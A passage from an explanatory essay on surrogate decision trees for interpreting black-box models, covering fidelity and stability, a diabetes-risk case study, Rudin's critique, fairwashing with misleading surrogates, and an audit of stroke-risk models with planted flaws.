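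Fidelity scores did not reflect the instability, because many different trees can match a model about equally well. In the simulation, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs whether the limit was 10,000 or a million. The later journal version, also titled *Approximation trees*, found the same on real data, where raising the limit made the trees more reproducible but left their fidelity unchanged.

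Other kinds of surrogate behave similarly. Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest and found that redrawing the generated inputs changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling all features separately changed it in 20% of cases, although the surrogates disagreed with the forest by almost the same amount. *φ-Table* (2025) repeated its extractions 20 times per data set and found that some surrogates had only moderate fidelity but very stable coefficients. It recommends reporting fidelity and stability side by side.

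Lu and Lee measure the stability of each split by how often repeated runs choose the same feature and how much the threshold varies when they do. Their algorithm determines each split 100 times with new inputs and keeps the most common feature and threshold. This stops small errors near the top from spreading, since a shifted threshold changes the data for every split below it. Because the procedure is slow, they use it only for the few splits that people will read and let an ordinary algorithm grow the rest of the tree. In a simulation, repeated runs chose the same feature every time for eight of the nine splits and 97% of the time for the ninth. However, the simulation had only two features to choose from, so it was an easier test than the diabetes data, which has 384.

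Two trees can also look different and make nearly the same predictions. By the same argument as for accuracy, two trees with 95% fidelity on the same distribution must agree with each other on at least 90% of inputs. Trees that test the same thresholds in a different order can even make identical predictions. Comparing nodes can therefore count such trees as different, so it makes sense to also report how often their predictions agree. If the predictions agree but the top splits do not, the trees' decision boundary is more trustworthy than the order of their tests.

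All of these experiments keep the original model fixed. Retraining the model on slightly different data could also change the tree, but Zhou and colleagues left this for future work. If a bank retrains its model every year, a tree that is stable for this year's model may look quite different next year.

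## What does high fidelity permit one to say about the model?

High fidelity directly supports only the conclusion that the tree usually predicts the same class as the original model on inputs like the test inputs. People often want to conclude more. Suppose a surrogate tree for the bank's model has 97% fidelity and first splits on income. A reader might make any of three claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond fidelity |
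|---|---|---|
| The tree predicts the model's outputs | The model rejects most applicants with incomes of 30 or less | None for similar applicants; new queries for other groups or regions |
| The model uses the features in the tree | A higher income alone would change the model's decision | Queries that change one feature and keep the others fixed |
| The tree describes the world | People with low incomes default more often | True outcomes, and evidence about causes if the claim is causal |

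If the tree and the model are functionally equivalent, changing a feature has the same effect on both, so the tree shows which features affect the model's predictions. If they are not equivalent, the tree can still reach high fidelity by splitting on a feature the model ignores, as with the copied income column. Even an equivalent tree does not establish anything about the world, because the model may be wrong.

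### The case for surrogates

Surrogates are useful because readable models sometimes predict worse than black boxes. In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim compared models of diabetes risk by the probability that a model scores a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without it. This probability was 0.84 for a random forest, 0.80 for a rule list, 0.79 for a sparse logistic regression and 0.70 for an ordinary decision tree. They propose using the forest for predictions and having experts inspect a surrogate tree. They argue that if the tree approximates the forest well, any significant bias in the forest should carry over to the tree.

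Surrogates also help people who have no say in which model is used. A regulator can't replace a bank's model with a simpler one, but may be able to query it.

### Can people read the trees?

Bastani and colleagues tested this on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students saw the diabetes forest described in two ways, as a surrogate tree with 31 nodes and as a rule list, which is a sequence of if-then rules where the first rule that applies gives the prediction. They answered five questions about each description, such as whether otherwise healthy patients over 50 were at high risk, or which patients a campaign against smoking should target.

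The students answered more questions correctly with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. They had particular trouble with the order of the rules. On one question, they had to notice that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

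Three more questions were about the controller that balances a pole on a cart. For these, the students compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules in no fixed order. They did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Reading a tree correctly is useful only if the answer also holds for the model, so the researchers also computed the answers from the models where they could, which was for four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answer was right on all four and the rule list's on three. For the controller, both the tree and the rule list gave the right answer to every question.

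This check included questions about changing a feature. To find out how quitting smoking affects the forest's predictions for a group of smokers $C$, one calculates

$$E[f(x) \mid C,\ \text{do}(\text{smoker} = \text{no})] - E[f(x) \mid C],$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk". The "do" means changing the smoking entry in each record and leaving the rest alone. This is the kind of evidence that a claim about features needs. It gives the effect on the forest's prediction, which may differ from the effect of quitting on a patient's health.

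Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the participants highly specialized. The study also tested only comprehension and did not ask students to judge whether the forest was safe to use.

### What a diabetes tree revealed

The most useful result came from showing the diabetes tree to physicians. The tree classified most patients over 50 with high cholesterol as high risk, but classified them as low risk if they had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or took a certain arthritis drug. This surprised the physicians, who knew of no way these conditions protect against diabetes. Nail infections are in fact more common among diabetics.

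They suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. Patients without any diagnosis may not have seen a doctor at all. Bastani and colleagues examined this using records of 9,370 patients from 375 other healthcare providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients with no visits in the past year than in patients with one visit. The rate rose again with further visits, as one would expect if sicker people see doctors more often.

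The pattern fits the physicians' explanation, though it does not prove that the doctors' advice lowered the risk. It is still a good reason to drop the plan to use the forest to select patients for preventive care. Under that plan, people whose risk was low only because they had been receiving care could lose it.

This example involves all three claims. The researchers found a pattern in the tree and confirmed that the forest followed it too. They then needed patient records and medical knowledge to interpret it. Ranking the forest's features by influence would probably not have revealed the problem, since none of the features in this branch was among the 40 most influential. Abdominal pain, for instance, was almost uncorrelated with high risk overall (0.008) but negatively correlated with it within this group (−0.098).

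### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model.

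The point about discarding the model is right where a small equivalent tree exists. The 12-leaf tree for the pulsar data, for example, could replace its forest. For other surrogates, the objection depends on whether the user can tell where the errors are. Suppose a tree has 90% fidelity overall, with 99% fidelity in leaves that cover 70% of inputs and 69% fidelity in the rest. A user who knows only the overall figure has to doubt every rule, but one who knows the fidelity of each leaf can rely on the rules from the high-fidelity leaves and query the model directly for other inputs.

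Reporting fidelity for each leaf may still not be enough, because a tree can match the model well for some groups of people and badly for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for small surrogate trees on four data sets. The table shows how many percentage points below the average fidelity was for the group with the lowest fidelity.

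| Prediction task | Groups compared | Logistic regression as original model | Neural network as original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Most of these differences are small, but average fidelity would have seriously misled a user about one group of bar-exam candidates. Giving each group equal weight in the tree's training data did not help on most of the data sets. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a group therefore has to measure fidelity for that group.

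Rudin instead proposes using a readable model from the start, which also leaves one model to check for errors rather than two. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin's advice seems sound where such a model exists and one is free to choose it. For diabetes, the best readable model scored 0.80 and the forest scored 0.84, so a provider would have to decide whether that difference justifies using a black box.

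### Same predictions, different features

Rudin also warns that a surrogate may use completely different features from the model it describes. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

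The opposite error is to conclude that a model ignores race because its surrogate does. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed how easily this can happen. They first asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two desired features. They wrote it as a set of if-then rules so that people could also judge the model itself. They fitted three surrogates, also sets of rules, and controlled which features each could use. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

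| Description shown | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The students trusted the model when its description left out race and gender, even though the instructions warned them that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity could not have helped them detect the problem, since it was nearly the same for all three surrogates. A surrogate tree can mislead people in the same way if the sensitive columns are deleted before it is fitted.

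Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when such a surrogate must exist. Let $L$ be the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the model. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the share on which the best black box without the forbidden features disagrees with it. Describing that black box with a readable surrogate may also cost some fidelity if the surrogate has to avoid the forbidden features, and $\varepsilon_A$ is this cost. Some surrogate without the forbidden features then disagrees with the original model on at most

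$$L + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

of inputs. With values of 2%, 1% and 1%, this comes to 5%, so a surrogate with at least 95% fidelity can hide the forbidden features. The term $\varepsilon_R$ is small whenever other features nearly determine the forbidden ones, as a postcode may do for race.

As a remedy, they let six other students ask for separate descriptions of the model's behaviour by race and gender. Only one of the six still trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the approach makes sense, because a description split by race shows any difference in how the model treats the groups.

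### Fairwashing

A company could use this freedom to make an unfair model look fair, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named and demonstrated. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable prediction:

$$\big|P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0)\big|,$$

where $s$ marks the group, such as men and women. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimize

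$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules. A larger $\beta$ favours fairer-looking lists. A rule list is equivalent to a decision tree in which each test leads to a leaf on one side, so the results are directly relevant to surrogate trees.

They generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the unfairness of the original random forest, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

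| Data set | Fidelity | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the income forest but last in the rule list. The result for reoffending is less convincing, because a fidelity of 74.8% should already make an auditor suspicious. A surrogate with a single leaf would have zero unfairness because it gives everyone the same prediction, so a surrogate that looks fair is unremarkable unless its fidelity is well above that of a one-leaf tree.

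Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four data sets with logistic regression, rule lists and decision trees as surrogates. They report that logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the original model still had fidelity above 81% on the reoffending data set and above 90% on the other three.

They also tested whether an auditor could catch the manipulation by looking for a drop in fidelity. Fidelity stayed about the same for people whom the company had not used to fit the surrogate, and it changed little when the company replaced its model. One surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models for the same task.

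### Checks against a misleading surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues propose computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates with similarly high fidelity, rather than relying on one. If the range is wide, a company can pick a surrogate that looks fair, so an auditor should draw no conclusion about the model's fairness from the surrogate the company provides. In their experiments, the range was wider for models predicting income than for models predicting reoffending.

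Another check compares fidelity between groups. To see what it can and cannot detect, suppose a model approves 50% of 800 men and 30% of 200 women, while two surrogate trees each approve men and women at equal rates.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Overall fidelity | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 (50%) | 60 (30%) | | | |
| Tree A | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 96% | 100% | 80% |
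| Tree B | 320 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Tree A approves 40 women whom the model rejects. This lowers overall fidelity by only 4 points because women are a minority, but comparing fidelity between men and women reveals the discrepancy. Tree B rejects 80 men whom the model approves and approves 20 women whom the model rejects. Its fidelity is the same for both groups, so the comparison does not reveal that its errors favor women.

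The direction of the errors does reveal it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap in approval rates differs from the model's by exactly

$$e_{\text{women}} - e_{\text{men}},$$

where $e$ is the surrogate's approval rate in a group minus the model's. For tree A this is $0.2 - 0$, and for tree B it is $0.1 - (-0.1)$. Both equal 0.2, the whole of the hidden difference.

An auditor who can query the model can measure the gap from the model's own approval rates, without a surrogate. To find out whether the model uses sex directly, the auditor can change only that entry in each application and query the model again. Auditing is harder when the auditor can see the surrogate but not the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that, in general, no method can eliminate fairwashing. It also notes that an honest surrogate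 will show some differences in fidelity between groups because it is imperfect.

### What makes the model accurate may be missing

Even a high-fidelity surrogate that was not designed to mislead may leave out the patterns that make a model worth using. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output ($R^2 = 0.92$). But on the true costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, an ordinary linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. The network outperformed the linear model because of patterns that the surrogate did not capture.

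In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both within that range and in the top 10% of incomes. Its typical error was larger than the network's within the range (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller in the top 10% (0.84 against 0.93). One therefore could not tell from fidelity which of the two predicted better.

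These experiments concern linear surrogates of networks that predict numbers, so the figures don't apply to trees. But a surrogate tree can also have high fidelity and still be less accurate than a tree trained on the true labels. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and a tree trained on the true labels is 87% accurate. By the earlier bound on accuracy, a surrogate tree with 95% fidelity to the network may be only 85% accurate. Anyone using a surrogate to explain why a model predicts well should first check that the surrogate outperforms a simple model trained on the true labels.

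### Does a faithful surrogate reveal flaws?

The diabetes tree revealed a serious flaw, but one success does not show how often surrogates miss them. To measure that, one needs models with known flaws. Liu and Yang created such models in their audit of November 2026. They trained eight models on data from stroke patients and made three copies of each, planting one flaw in every copy:

- a risk that is too low for patients who meet two or three conditions, who made up 6% to 13% of all patients;
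- a known risk factor whose effect is reversed;
- a sudden jump or drop in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query them, and its instructions described the three kinds of planted flaw but didn't identify the flawed models. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

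The language model also raised many false or minor alarms. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the program did not find in the model.

Liu and Yang also examined claims about the world. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. Many of the listed relationships were noise that the clean models had learned.

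The audit does not show whether a faithful surrogate reveals a flaw. The language model's surrogates were not trees but the long formulas mentioned earlier, which summed linear effects, effects that begin at a threshold, and products of two features. The language model listed the flaws separately, and nobody tested whether a reader could have found them in the formulas.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss a flaw in the model. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2.25, and a planted flaw lowers them by 1 for 8% of patients. A surrogate that matches the model except for this flaw has an error variance of $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.074$, so its $R^2$ is still 0.967.

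A univariate tree may be well suited to finding the first kind of flaw, because a group such as "unconscious and at least 75 years old" is a box that a leaf can match exactly. However, a small tree may use all its splits on stronger effects before it isolates that group. A sudden jump in risk would be harder to recognize, because univariate trees represent every change as a step. A threshold at age 70 could mean either a jump in the model or a gradual rise. Querying the model at ages just below and above 70, with everything else fixed, would show which.
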